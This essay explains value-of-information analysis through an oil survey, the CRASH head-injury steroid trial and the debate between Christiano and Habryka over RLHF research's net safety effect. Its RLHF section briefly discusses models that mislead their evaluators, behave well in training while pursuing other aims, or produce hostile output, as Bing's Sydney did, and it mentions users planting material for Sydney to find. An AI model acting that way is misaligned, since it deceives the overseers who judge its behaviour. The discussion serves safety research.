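| 0 | 39.9 | 27.2 |
| 50 | 19.8 | 48.3 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 27.2 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 5.8 |

Risk aversion lowers the value of information in the first two rows and raises it in the other three. The first two rows illustrate a theorem Mehrez proved in 1985. If the expected value of going ahead is no higher than that of the alternative, a risk-averse chooser never pays more for perfect information than a risk-neutral one. Such a chooser was already inclined to refuse, and risk aversion makes them more certain. If the expected value of going ahead is well above zero, risk aversion makes a confident funder less sure about going ahead, so the information is more useful to them.

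The effect can also reverse for a single grant as the funder becomes more cautious. With a mean of 50, perfect information is worth 19.8 to a risk-neutral funder and 48.3 to one with a risk tolerance of 100. Its value drops to 35.7 at a tolerance of 50 and to 22.8 at 25, because a funder that cautious would firmly refuse the grant. This is the other half of Hilton's result, that risk aversion has no consistent effect on the value of information. Using a different method, Whitmeyer similarly concludes that a change in someone's attitude to risk can't be relied on to make all information more valuable to them, except in special cases that would no longer hold if the payoffs changed slightly.

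In all these variations, information is still worth most when the chooser has no preference between their best options, as Delquié's theorem implies. For a risk-neutral funder whose alternative is to do nothing, this happens at a mean of zero.

### Studies that can be wrong

No real study reveals X exactly. The signal correlation, ρ, measures how closely a study's result tracks the true X, from 0 for a useless study to 1 for a perfect one. If the result and X are jointly normal, the funder's new estimate after seeing the result is:

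*new estimate = mean + ρσs*

Here, s is the result, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before the study, the new estimate is normally distributed around the present mean, with a standard deviation of ρσ.

A risk-neutral funder acts on the estimate, so the most that a study can do for them is to move it. The study is therefore worth as much as perfect information about a grant with the same mean and the smaller standard deviation ρσ. Putting ρσ in place of σ in the normal formula gives the value of an imperfect study:

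*value = ρσ [φ(c/ρ) − (|c|/ρ) Φ(−|c|/ρ)]*

If ρ is 1, this is the EVPI. If the funder is indifferent, c is 0 and the expression reduces to ρσφ(0), which is ρ times the EVPI. If the funder is not indifferent, an imperfect study loses value both because it moves the estimate less than perfect information would and because the distance to the point where the funder would change their mind is larger relative to that movement. The table shows the value of several studies of the invented grant, with no funding bar.

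| Mean | Perfect information | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 0.42 | almost 0 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.16 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A study with a correlation of 0.5 leaves most of the uncertainty in place, reducing the standard deviation of X only from 100 to about 87. It still provides half the value of perfect information for a funder whose mean is zero, but only a twentieth for a funder whose mean is 100. The value of a study therefore peaks much more sharply at indifference when the study is weak, and a funder who leans clearly one way needs either a strong study or no study.

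Bickel draws rules of thumb from this formula. Unless the chooser likes risk, a study is worth at most ρ times as much as perfect information. It is often worth less than ρ² times as much, and always is if the chooser is risk-neutral and thinks there is at least a 73 per cent chance that one option is better than the other. In a different kind of decision, where the chooser sets an amount and the loss grows with the square of the error, a study is worth exactly ρ² times as much as perfect information.

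ρ may be hard to estimate. It depends partly on the size of the study and partly on whether the study measures the right thing. Suppose researchers can measure a project's effect over one year, and that effect has a correlation of 0.3 with X, the net benefit over the long run. The study's correlation with X can't exceed 0.3, however large and careful the study is. The best possible study of this kind is worth 12 at a mean of zero and less than 0.01 at a mean of 100.

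### An oil survey that isn't worth its price

Bickel applies the formula to the oil company whose well has a mean value of $10 million, a standard deviation of $20 million and an EVPI of $3.96 million. The company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million. Its geophysicist believes, based on results in similar areas, that the survey has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value.

Perfect information would be worth almost $4 million, but this figure, the EVPI, is only an upper limit on what the survey is worth, so it doesn't show that a survey at half that price is a good purchase. A survey half as good as perfect information would be worth half as much, about the $2 million it costs, only if the company had no preference between drilling and not drilling. Bickel has found that both practitioners and students find it compelling to assume that half as good means worth half as much.

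The calculation takes three steps:

1. The survey will move the company's estimate by a standard deviation of 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million.
2. The present estimate is $10 million above zero, so the survey has to lower it by at least one of these standard deviations before the company would decide not to drill. There is a 16 per cent chance of that.
3. The formula gives $10 million × (0.242 − 0.159), or about $0.83 million. (Bickel prints $0.84 million, a rounding difference.)

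The survey costs more than twice what it is worth. If the company paid $2 million for it, there is an 84 per cent chance that it would still drill the well as planned.

A more accurate survey, with a correlation 25 per cent higher at 0.625, would be worth about $1.5 million, an increase of 80 per cent. The correlation must be above 0.7 for the survey to be worth $2 million. If the company instead expected the well only to break even, the original survey would be worth almost $4 million and the company should buy it.

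Bickel also considers a version of the company with a risk tolerance of $100 million. It still prefers to drill, but less strongly, so the value of perfect information rises to $4.90 million and the value of the survey rises to $1.26 million, which is still less than the survey's price.

### Why a little evidence can be worth nothing

A small amount of evidence may have no value to someone who firmly prefers one option. If a grant will yield either +100 or −100, a funder who thinks +100 is 80 per cent likely will make the grant whether a small study raises or lowers that probability by seven percentage points.

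Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed more generally that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Free information can't have a negative value, so this result implies that its value must grow at an increasing rate over some range unless it is useless, as Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*.

The invented grant shows the same pattern. Suppose researchers can measure X repeatedly, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 173. A single measurement then has a correlation of 0.5 with X, and averaging more measurements raises the correlation.

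| Number of measurements | ρ | Value at a mean of 0 | Value at a mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 25.2 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 28.2 | 2.51 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 30.2 | 3.28 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 34.5 | 5.33 |

For a funder at a mean of 0, the first measurement is worth 19.9 and the second adds 5.3. For a funder at a mean of 100, the first is worth 0.42 and the second adds 1.12. If each measurement costs 1, this funder would lose 0.58 by buying one and 0.49 by buying three. If each costs 0.6, buying one still loses money, but three cost 1.8 and are worth 2.51. So even if a small pilot of a research programme changes nobody's mind, a larger study may still be worthwhile.

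De Lara and Gossner give the example of someone deciding whether to insure a valuable object and for how much. If this person thinks a loss is unlikely and doesn't plan to insure, a small enough clue about the risk is worth nothing, because even bad news won't make them buy a policy. If they are undecided, or already plan to insure and only have to choose the amount of cover, even a small clue has some value.

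The value of a clue depends on how it arrives as well as on its size. De Lara and Gossner compare a steady, noisy reading with a watch for rare events. A steady reading changes beliefs by small amounts. Its first moments are worth nothing to a confident chooser, but for an undecided one, its value per minute grows without limit as the period gets shorter. During a watch for rare events, usually nothing happens and beliefs hardly change, but a single event may change them a lot. If one event would be enough to reverse the decision, even a short watch has some value to a confident chooser.

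For example, the funder who gives the grant an 80 per cent chance of yielding +100 could pay for a different study, with a 5 per cent chance of finding a serious problem that would lower the probability to 10 per cent. Otherwise the probability rises to about 84 per cent. On average this study moves the funder's probability by seven points, the same as the small study that was worth nothing. But if it finds the problem, the funder avoids an expected loss of 80, so the study is worth 0.05 × 80, or 4. A confident funder with a small research budget may do better to look for evidence that is unlikely but would change the decision than to refine the present estimate.

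The claim that a little information is worth nothing therefore doesn't hold in general. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) note that the original proof assumes finite numbers of states and signals. Most analyses of how much information to buy don't fit those assumptions, so Chade and Schlee look for conditions that give the same result in a more general setting.

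The claim also depends on how one measures the amount of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures it by how far beliefs are expected to move, and considers the best and worst studies of each size. If the chooser always gets the most useful study of a given size, even the smallest amount of information has positive value at the margin, and returns never increase. If the chooser always gets the least useful one, a small amount is worth nothing for almost every starting belief. The two seven-point studies differ in this way.

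### When to buy a study

A funder should buy a study only if its value for the decision exceeds its full cost. There are three ways to check this, each needing more information than the last:

1. If the study costs more than the EVPI, reject it. The funder needs only their present beliefs about X for this.
2. If it costs more than ρ times the EVPI, reject it. This also needs a rough idea of how accurate the study would be.
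3. Otherwise, work out its value with the full formula and compare that with the cost.

The oil survey passes the first check, since $2 million is less than $3.96 million. It narrowly fails the second, because $2 million is more than half of $3.96 million, which is $1.98 million. The company could have rejected the survey without using the full formula.

When one study informs several decisions, the funder should add up its value across all of them. If a single survey revealed as much about each of three identical wells as it does about one, it would be worth about $2.5 million, and the company should buy it. A study that isn't worth its price to any single funder may also be worth it to a group of funders who face the same choice.

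Any harm from waiting for a study also counts against it. Suppose the results take a year, and that delay shrinks the grant's effect, good or bad, by a tenth. A funder with a mean of 0 loses little by waiting. They expect a value of 0 from choosing now and 35.9 (90 per cent of 39.9) from waiting for perfect information.

For a funder with a mean of 100, the same delay outweighs the value of perfect information. They expect 100 from making the grant now. With perfect information and no delay they would expect 108.3, but waiting loses a tenth of that, which leaves 97.5. They would do better to make the grant immediately, even if the information were free. Waiting makes sense only if the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 8 per cent.

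The funder could also make the grant now and study it while it runs, stopping if the results are bad. For the funder with a mean of 100, perfect information after a year would then be worth 90 per cent of 8.3, or 7.5, because they keep the first year's benefit and can still avoid nine tenths of any harm. This works only if the harm stops when the funding does. If the grant pays for something the funder can't take back, such as a published method or a trained workforce, the study can inform that decision only if it comes first.

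## Steroids for head injury: a treatment whose sign a trial settled

For more than 30 years, doctors gave corticosteroids to people with head injuries without knowing whether the drugs reduced or increased deaths. The practice grew out of a 1961 report by Galicich and French that 28 of 34 patients with brain swelling, caused by a tumour or following surgery, improved rapidly on the drugs. *Corticosteroids in acute traumatic brain injury* (Alderson and Roberts, 1997) describes how doctors then extended the treatment to head injuries, where swelling and raised pressure inside the skull are common in patients who die.

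By the 1990s, doctors disagreed about whether to use corticosteroids for head injury. Just under half of the intensive care units in a British survey used them. In its guidelines on severe head injury, the Brain Trauma Foundation advised against them and claimed a high degree of clinical certainty, although it had looked at only six trials and had not combined their results.

### What the small trials left open

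Alderson and Roberts found 14 randomised trials with usable results, with 2,073 patients in total, or about 150 per trial. Thirteen of the trials reported deaths. Among patients not given steroids, 35.4 per cent died. Pooling the results, Alderson and Roberts estimated that steroids lowered the risk of death by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 5.7 points to an increase of 2.5. The odds ratio (the odds of dying with steroids divided by the odds without them) was 0.91, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.12.

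Alderson and Roberts then repeated the analysis using only the trials that best concealed which treatment the next patient would get. Concealment matters because a doctor who knows the next treatment can steer healthier patients towards one group. In these trials the odds ratio for death was 1.04, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.30, so the best estimate was now that steroids slightly increased the risk of death. The reviewers noted that the shift might be due to chance. They concluded that they could not rule out either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, and called for a trial of about 20,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in the risk of death from 35.4 to 32.8 per cent.

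### What an answer was worth beforehand

The pooled estimate is enough to work out roughly what such a trial was worth before anyone ran it. Let X be the reduction in the risk of death, in percentage points, and suppose doctors' beliefs about X follow a normal distribution that matches the pooled result.

1. The mean is 1.8.
2. A 95 per cent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. This one is 8.2 points wide, so the spread is about 2.1.
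3. The mean is therefore 0.86 standard deviations above zero, which gives steroids a 20 per cent chance of raising the death rate.
4. The normal formula gives an EVPI of 2.1 × (0.276 − 0.168), or about 0.23 percentage points. That is 2.3 deaths prevented for every 1,000 patients.

The CRASH trial management group (2001), in *The CRASH trial protocol*, expected a clear result to affect the treatment of "a few hundred thousand patients a year". If we assume 200,000 patients, and that doctors everywhere would follow the balance of the evidence both before and after the trial, perfect information would prevent about 460 deaths a year.

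With only the best-concealed trials, the same method gives a mean of about −0.9 and a spread of about 2.6. Because the mean is closer to zero and the spread is wider, the EVPI nearly triples, to about 0.65 points, or 1,300 deaths a year. A reader who trusted only these trials would have changed their mind about which treatment to prefer and would have had more reason to want another trial.

The 13 earlier trials had been too small to settle whether steroids help or harm. The next table applies the formula for noisy studies to trials of different sizes, using the pooled result of all 13 trials and assuming 200,000 patients a year, equal-sized groups and a death rate of 35.4 per cent.

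| Patients in the trial | Standard error of the result (points) | Signal correlation (ρ) | Expected deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.5 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 360 |
| 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 400 |
| Perfect information | 0 | 1 | 460 |

A trial of 300 patients, twice the average size of the earlier ones, would have been worth less than 1 per cent as much as perfect information. It had less than a 1 per cent chance of moving the estimate below zero, so doctors who followed the evidence would almost certainly have carried on as before. A trial of 20,000 would have been worth nearly 90 per cent as much as perfect information.

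The trial that followed cost £2.2 million, according to *Expected health benefits of additional evidence* (Claxton, Griffin and colleagues, 2013). If it prevented 400 deaths in the first year alone, that is £5,500 per death. Claxton and colleagues estimate that the UK's National Health Service (NHS) spends about £75,000 to avoid one premature death. The figure of 400 depends on the assumed number of patients, but with a tenth as many, the trial would still have cost only £55,000 per death prevented.

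### The result

The CRASH trial (Corticosteroid Randomisation After Significant Head injury) enrolled adults with impaired consciousness who had injured their heads within the previous eight hours. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a 48-hour infusion of either the corticosteroid methylprednisolone or a placebo. In May 2004 the data monitoring committee showed the results to the trial's steering committee, which stopped recruitment at 10,008 of the planned 20,000 patients.

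The trial's first report, *Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days in 10008 adults* (2004), gives the deaths within two weeks:

| | Steroid | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,052 | 893 |
| Share of patients | 21.1% | 17.9% |

The relative risk of death was 1.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.27. Steroids caused roughly one extra death for every 31 patients treated, and the researchers could not explain why. *Final results of MRC CRASH* (Edwards, Arango and colleagues, 2005) reported that the difference persisted at six months, when 25.7 per cent of the steroid group had died, compared with 22.3 per cent of the placebo group. Death or severe disability was also more common with steroids, at 38.1 against 36.3 per cent, though the confidence interval just included no difference.

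The death rates at two weeks correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.23. This is above the upper limit of 1.12 that Alderson and Roberts had calculated from all 13 trials, but within the confidence interval from the best-concealed trials. A confidence interval allows for chance but not for flaws in the trials, so the spread of 2.1 points was probably too small. Widening it to allow for bias would have given the trial a higher estimated value.

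The assumed death rate, however, raised the EVPI estimate. CRASH admitted people with milder injuries, and far fewer of its placebo patients died than the 35.4 per cent in the earlier trials. At a lower death rate, the same odds ratio means a smaller change in risk. If the rate were 17.9 per cent, the EVPI for 200,000 patients would be about 290 deaths a year instead of 460.

Claxton and colleagues warn against valuing the trial by the harm it uncovered, because that result was only one of those it might have produced. If all 200,000 patients had been receiving steroids, stopping would prevent about 6,400 deaths a year, 14 times the figure worked out before the trial. If no doctor had been using steroids, the same result would have saved nobody, but the decision to fund the trial would have been just as sound. We also can't tell from this case how often promising treatments turn out to do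 harm. It is well known partly because the result was a surprise, and trials that confirm what doctors already do attract less attention.

### A published estimate of the trial's value

Health economists use value-of-information analysis to decide which medical research to fund. After the CRASH result was known, a group at the University of York applied the method to the trial in several publications, using only evidence from before the trial. Claxton and colleagues combined 19 earlier trials and estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.93, with a 26 per cent chance that steroids were harmful. They put the value of settling the question at 40 deaths averted a year in the UK alone.

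McKenna, Griffin and Claxton (2013), in *Value of Information for CRASH*, calculate how many avoidable deaths a year Britain should expect under each policy. The figure is 40 if every patient receives steroids, because the drugs might be harmful, and 199 if none do, because the drugs might work. These are the expected harm and the expected help, and the EVPI is the smaller of the two, 40 deaths a year.

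Only about 12 per cent of British patients received steroids, compared with 64 per cent in the United States. At the British rate, the expected loss was 180 deaths a year. A trial could avoid all of this loss, but on these figures about 140 of the deaths came from doctors not following the existing evidence. In principle, persuading them to prescribe more steroids would have avoided those deaths without any research. In practice, it would have made matters worse, because the drugs turned out to be harmful.

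The favourable estimate also depended on the choice of statistical model. It came from a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial and so gives small trials relatively more weight. The small trials were generally the ones that favoured steroids. A fixed-effect analysis, which assumes one true effect, did not favour steroids.

Counting disability also reversed the estimate. On the evidence before CRASH, McKenna and colleagues expected fewer deaths with steroids (33.5 per cent, against 35.3 without them) but more survivors in a vegetative state (4.8 against 3.8) or with severe disability (13.5 against 10.7). Claxton and colleagues converted these outcomes into years of full health and found that steroids had only a 37 per cent chance of doing good. Perfect information was worth 1,067 years of full health annually in the UK. A trial that recorded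 only deaths would have had limited value, because the drugs might save people's lives but leave many of them severely disabled.

To compare this with the trial's cost, Claxton and colleagues assumed that the evidence would stay useful until 2015, 15 years after the researchers proposed the trial. With future years discounted, the total came to 8,946 years of full health. The trial's £2.2 million would have bought about 110 such years elsewhere in the NHS, and buying all 8,946 would have taken £179 million. *Methods to place a value on additional evidence* (McKenna, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) later put that sum at £205 million.

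These totals are for perfect information, but Griffin, Claxton and McKenna (2010), in *The Value of Evidence*, had already valued the trial itself. Provided doctors acted on the result, they found, the trial as designed was worth more than it cost, even after counting losses to the patients who took part.

That proviso also affects how large the trial needed to be. Claxton and colleagues thought a smaller trial might have resolved most of the uncertainty sooner and more cheaply. But if doctors would change their practice only for a statistically significant result, the planned 20,000 patients looked about right. Practice changed dramatically after CRASH. When the York group added the trial's results to the earlier evidence, the value of further research fell from 1,067 to about 3 years of full health per year.

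### A treatment that researchers kept testing

The same report by Claxton and colleagues covers streptokinase, a treatment that dissolves blood clots. Researchers ran 29 trials of it in heart attack patients between 1959 and 1988, and the value of information fell as the trials accumulated. The estimates below are for the UK, and each uses only the trials completed by its date.

| Evidence up to | Chance that streptokinase reduces deaths | Value of perfect information (deaths a year) |
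|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 69% | 6,264 |
| 1974 | 91% | 306 |
| 1979 | 98% | 27 |

As the evidence that streptokinase helped patients grew stronger, the value of certainty fell almost to zero. By 1979, the expected harm to patients left untreated in the next trial exceeded the largest benefit that a year's patients could expect from its findings. Ten more trials followed. Some may have been justified because they also compared streptokinase with other drugs, but the question of whether it worked no longer justified a trial. Claxton and colleagues argue that encouraging wider use of streptokinase would have saved more lives than testing it again, and that waiting for statistical significance had already led to deaths.

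### What made the question answerable

CRASH quickly measured the outcome that mattered most, death. Deaths are easy to record, and most of those within six months occurred in the first two weeks. Disability took longer to assess, but the researchers had six-month results for 96.7 per cent of the patients.

Because patients were assigned at random, only the treatment and chance could make the two groups differ. With 10,000 patients, chance could not plausibly explain 159 extra deaths. If researchers had instead compared the same number of patients according to whether their doctors chose steroids, they might not have known whether the drugs or the severity of the injuries caused any difference in deaths.

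The trial could recruit so many patients because hospitals had little extra work to do. The CRASH trial (2001) protocol required no special tests, no other changes to treatment and very little data. According to *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury*, 239 hospitals in 49 countries took part.

Doctors also face this decision repeatedly in much the same form, so one answer applies to every later patient. No single hospital could have justified the expense of a trial. On the figures above, a hospital that treated 100 such patients a year could have expected a trial of 20,000 people to prevent about one death among its own patients every five years.

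## Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback

A large trial settled the disagreement over whether steroids help after a head injury. Safety researchers disagree just as sharply about whether research on RLHF has done more good than harm, but no trial can show what would have happened without it. Their disagreement is about what companies, investors and other researchers would have done if a few people at OpenAI had worked on something else.

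### How RLHF works and why safety researchers developed it

RLHF starts with a language model trained to predict text. People compare several responses from the model to the same request and say which they prefer. Researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error for a score, to adjust the first model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. TIME points out that people don't have to spell out what they want, only say whether the system has done it. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy good examples. Much of the dispute is about how much RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning.

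Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017, was one of the principal architects of RLHF. In January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended the research in a blog post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano (2023) writes that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system (to make it act as people intend) is to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical because human judgements are expensive, so they had little interest in the deeper problem that people may misjudge the actions of a very capable system. Christiano wanted to work on that problem, but every method he had in mind also needed a model to learn from expensive judgements, so he started with RLHF.

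The first project, in 2017, went better than he expected. An early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2019, a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed the first RLHF project on language models, and others at OpenAI then began using the method in products.

### Why it might have helped

Christiano argues that it is hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems before anyone has solved the basic ones. Few people will believe a prediction that RLHF will fail subtly if nobody has built it, and fewer still if existing models misbehave in cruder ways. Building it also shows which worries deserve attention. By his account, much of the earlier alignment research mattered only if RLHF turned out to need an impractical amount of human feedback.

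Later methods use the same parts. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. Both need a model that can learn from scarce human judgements. Christiano thinks both could plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than people.

He adds that engineers learn to make alignment methods work by making one work, and that they will need this skill even if the final method is very different. A safety community that avoided everything useful to industry might do no engineering.

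In the comments on the post, Christiano named the argument against these benefits that he found most compelling. Most of the work that followed RLHF went poorly with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seemed to start working only with later models. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that suited smaller models. He had expected debate to give interesting results with models that turned out to be about 100 times too small. On this argument, the benefits are still positive but smaller, so any harm could outweigh them more easily.

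### Why it might have done harm

The most disputed criticism is that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous ones. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He also expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of the field's progress, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

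Christiano also thought slowing progress by avoiding RLHF would achieve less than it seemed to. If companies and the public underestimate AI for longer, he argued, they will increase spending more abruptly when they realize what it can do. He would prefer the first training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to jump. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so he is less concerned about losing time before then. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public opposes new ones.

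A second objection to RLHF is that it hides problems. It trains a model to look good to its judges even though the model may still be bad, so companies might feel safe and never look for a deeper fix. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or use weak judges whose verdicts stronger judges can check. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of the most important failure, in which a model misleads its evaluators. Without RLHF, he expected companies to hide the same faults with cruder methods. This answers the claim that companies would otherwise have fixed the causes, but RLHF might still do more harm than the cruder methods if it hides the faults more thoroughly.

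The third charge is that RLHF makes an approach that cannot work seem credible. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that people cannot give good enough feedback quickly enough, especially in a conflict between AI systems, where they could not keep up or tell which actions do harm. Christiano accepted that this would be a powerful argument if the approach were hopeless, largely because most of the benefits would then be unreal. But he thought almost all the difficulties begin only above human-level ability, and nobody knows how far above. He also thought it was an open question whether simple countermeasures would stop a model from behaving well in training while pursuing other aims. He thought the existing arguments could support a 50 per cent probability that these countermeasures would fail, but not 90 per cent.

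Some critics also think that RLHF makes a model less safe than imitation does. One commenter argued that adjusting a model to be more polite, for example, alters its whole picture of the world in unpredictable ways. Christiano replied that supervised fine-tuning causes almost all the same changes, and that the difference in danger is probably small and would have to be measured by experiment.

### How much time the research cost

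Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged Christiano on the first charge. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. When an analyst reported that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

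Christiano objected that the same kind of reasoning would give enormous effects to many other causes, such as Google's decisions or the original GPT-3, until together they exceeded all the variation in investment. Habryka then set out how he reached his figure:

1. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion.
2. He thought it might vary by about 50 per cent, depending on market conditions and on which products succeeded.
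3. He attributed half of that variation to products, which gives $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent of this to be worth $10 billion, and he thought that was about right for the biggest AI product in years.

The mathematics supports Habryka more than Christiano's objection suggests. The variances of independent causes add up, but their typical effects do not, so if investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion. Another commenter instead disputed the first step, guessing that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023.

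With investment defined so broadly, Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that this might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought this money went more directly toward powerful AI than most AI investment does, which made it perhaps three to five times as harmful per dollar. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies.

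In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano also made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He thought it had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. He thought a bigger argument for harm was that people concerned with safety had helped to train language models at all.

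### Whether RLHF made the difference

Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano pointed to several others: OpenAI had considerably improved the underlying model, trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, and made it easy to try. He also said that many people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

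Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on responses that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano saw comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One commenter who used the models most days noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 than from that model to its successor. Another found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it was released.

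The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as their training data. A small gain in average quality might also hide a large drop in embarrassing responses, which matters to a big company whose users will try to make its product misbehave. Finally, some researchers count training on highly rated responses as RLHF. By that definition, text-davinci-002 is itself a product of RLHF, so its quality is not evidence that companies could have managed without the research.

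In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its Bing search engine, and it was soon producing hostile messages. Habryka considered this better evidence. Willison reported in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that OpenAI had licensed Microsoft an advanced model without RLHF, and that Microsoft had rushed it out to beat Google. In a later comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Branwen wrote that his guess had proved correct and that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 without RLHF.

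According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, OpenAI had shown Microsoft a model significantly more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. If Microsoft built its Sydney chatbot on that model without RLHF, the result was a worse product than ChatGPT, which used a weaker model trained with RLHF. Habryka called Sydney economically unviable and concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal.

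Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It inserted fresh web pages into its prompts, and users planted material for it to find. One commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not. An article in Communications of the ACM suggested instead that Microsoft had tried to reuse an existing RLHF system on a new model and that it had not worked there. Sydney is probably evidence for Habryka's view that RLHF was hard to replace, but it is a single case with several possible causes. A better test would give two teams the same base model and budget, let only one use RLHF, and compare how much people would pay for the results.

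### Later views

In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from October 2023, Patel asked Christiano whether the money and talent that ChatGPT drew into AI had been worth it. Christiano guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good, though he wasn't sure, and said slower AI development would be good on balance. He still thought alignment work was worthwhile because he expected it to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped AI up by as much as a year.

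He also guessed that if developers slowed down by a year now, they would later make up half to two thirds of the lost time by finding the easy improvements faster. He described RLHF as "mostly a case of acceleration" because he had expected someone to develop it eventually.

Christiano told Patel that alignment research could do net harm by speeding up AI progress only if other preparations, such as new laws and institutions, also needed the lost time. This seems right for alignment research as a whole, but an individual project could still contribute a week's worth of alignment progress while taking away a month in which other researchers would have made more progress than that.

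He also acknowledged a wider risk, which is that a method that makes AI do what its operator wants is useful to any operator, including an authoritarian government. Someone who thinks AI does more harm than good even without a takeover could reasonably conclude the same about alignment research.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), call RLHF the standard way to align language models with human preferences. Its adoption by so many companies shows that it was useful, but not how soon they would have developed it themselves. Habryka had asked for evidence of teams that arrived at RLHF without influence from OpenAI's safety researchers, and adoption after ChatGPT's success can't provide that. Opinion also remains divided. A small play-money market on Manifold, *Is RLHF good for AI safety?*, gave a 42 per cent chance that most voters in a poll of Manifold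 users would answer yes.

### An illustrative model of the dispute

Suppose a funder in 2017 had to decide whether to pay for the early RLHF research, and could consult both men's later guesses. Let X be the research's net benefit in days of useful safety preparation, which is the days gained because alignment research advanced minus the days lost because powerful AI arrived sooner.

The days lost equal the number of days by which ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward, times the share of that speedup due to the RLHF research, times the share of the lost time that developers would not have made up later anyway.

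For Christiano, the model uses 17.5 days for the release, the midpoint of his one to four weeks. It assumes a share of 20 per cent, which gives 3.5 days, matching his "few days". It counts 60 per cent of the time as recovered, based on the range he gave Patel, so the loss is 17.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 1.4 days. For Habryka, the model uses 84 days, the midpoint of his range, and a share of 50 per cent. He gave no figure for recovered time, so the model assumes none, and the loss is 42 days.

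Neither man estimated the gain in days. The model assumes that both would expect 20 days, with a standard deviation of 20, which leaves a 16 per cent chance that the research set safety back even apart from speeding up AI, perhaps by hiding problems. It also assumes that each man's loss has a standard deviation of half its size, that gain and loss are independent, and that both are normally distributed. The normal formula then gives these results:

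| Beliefs | Mean of X (days) | Spread | Chance of net harm | EVPI (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's figures | 18.6 | 20 | 18% | 1.9 |
| Habryka's figures | −22 | 29 | 78% | 3.7 |
| Even odds that either man is right | −1.7 | 32 | 48% | 12.1 |

Perfect information is worth three to six times as much to a funder who can't tell whether to believe Christiano or Habryka as to one who trusts either of them. The undecided funder would gain 9.3 of the 12.1 days by learning whose figures were right, without learning anything more about X. They would then support the research if Christiano was right, for an expected gain of 18.6 days, and turn it down if Habryka was.

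The next table shows what happens to each man's mean if he changes his mind about a single fact and adopts the other's figure.

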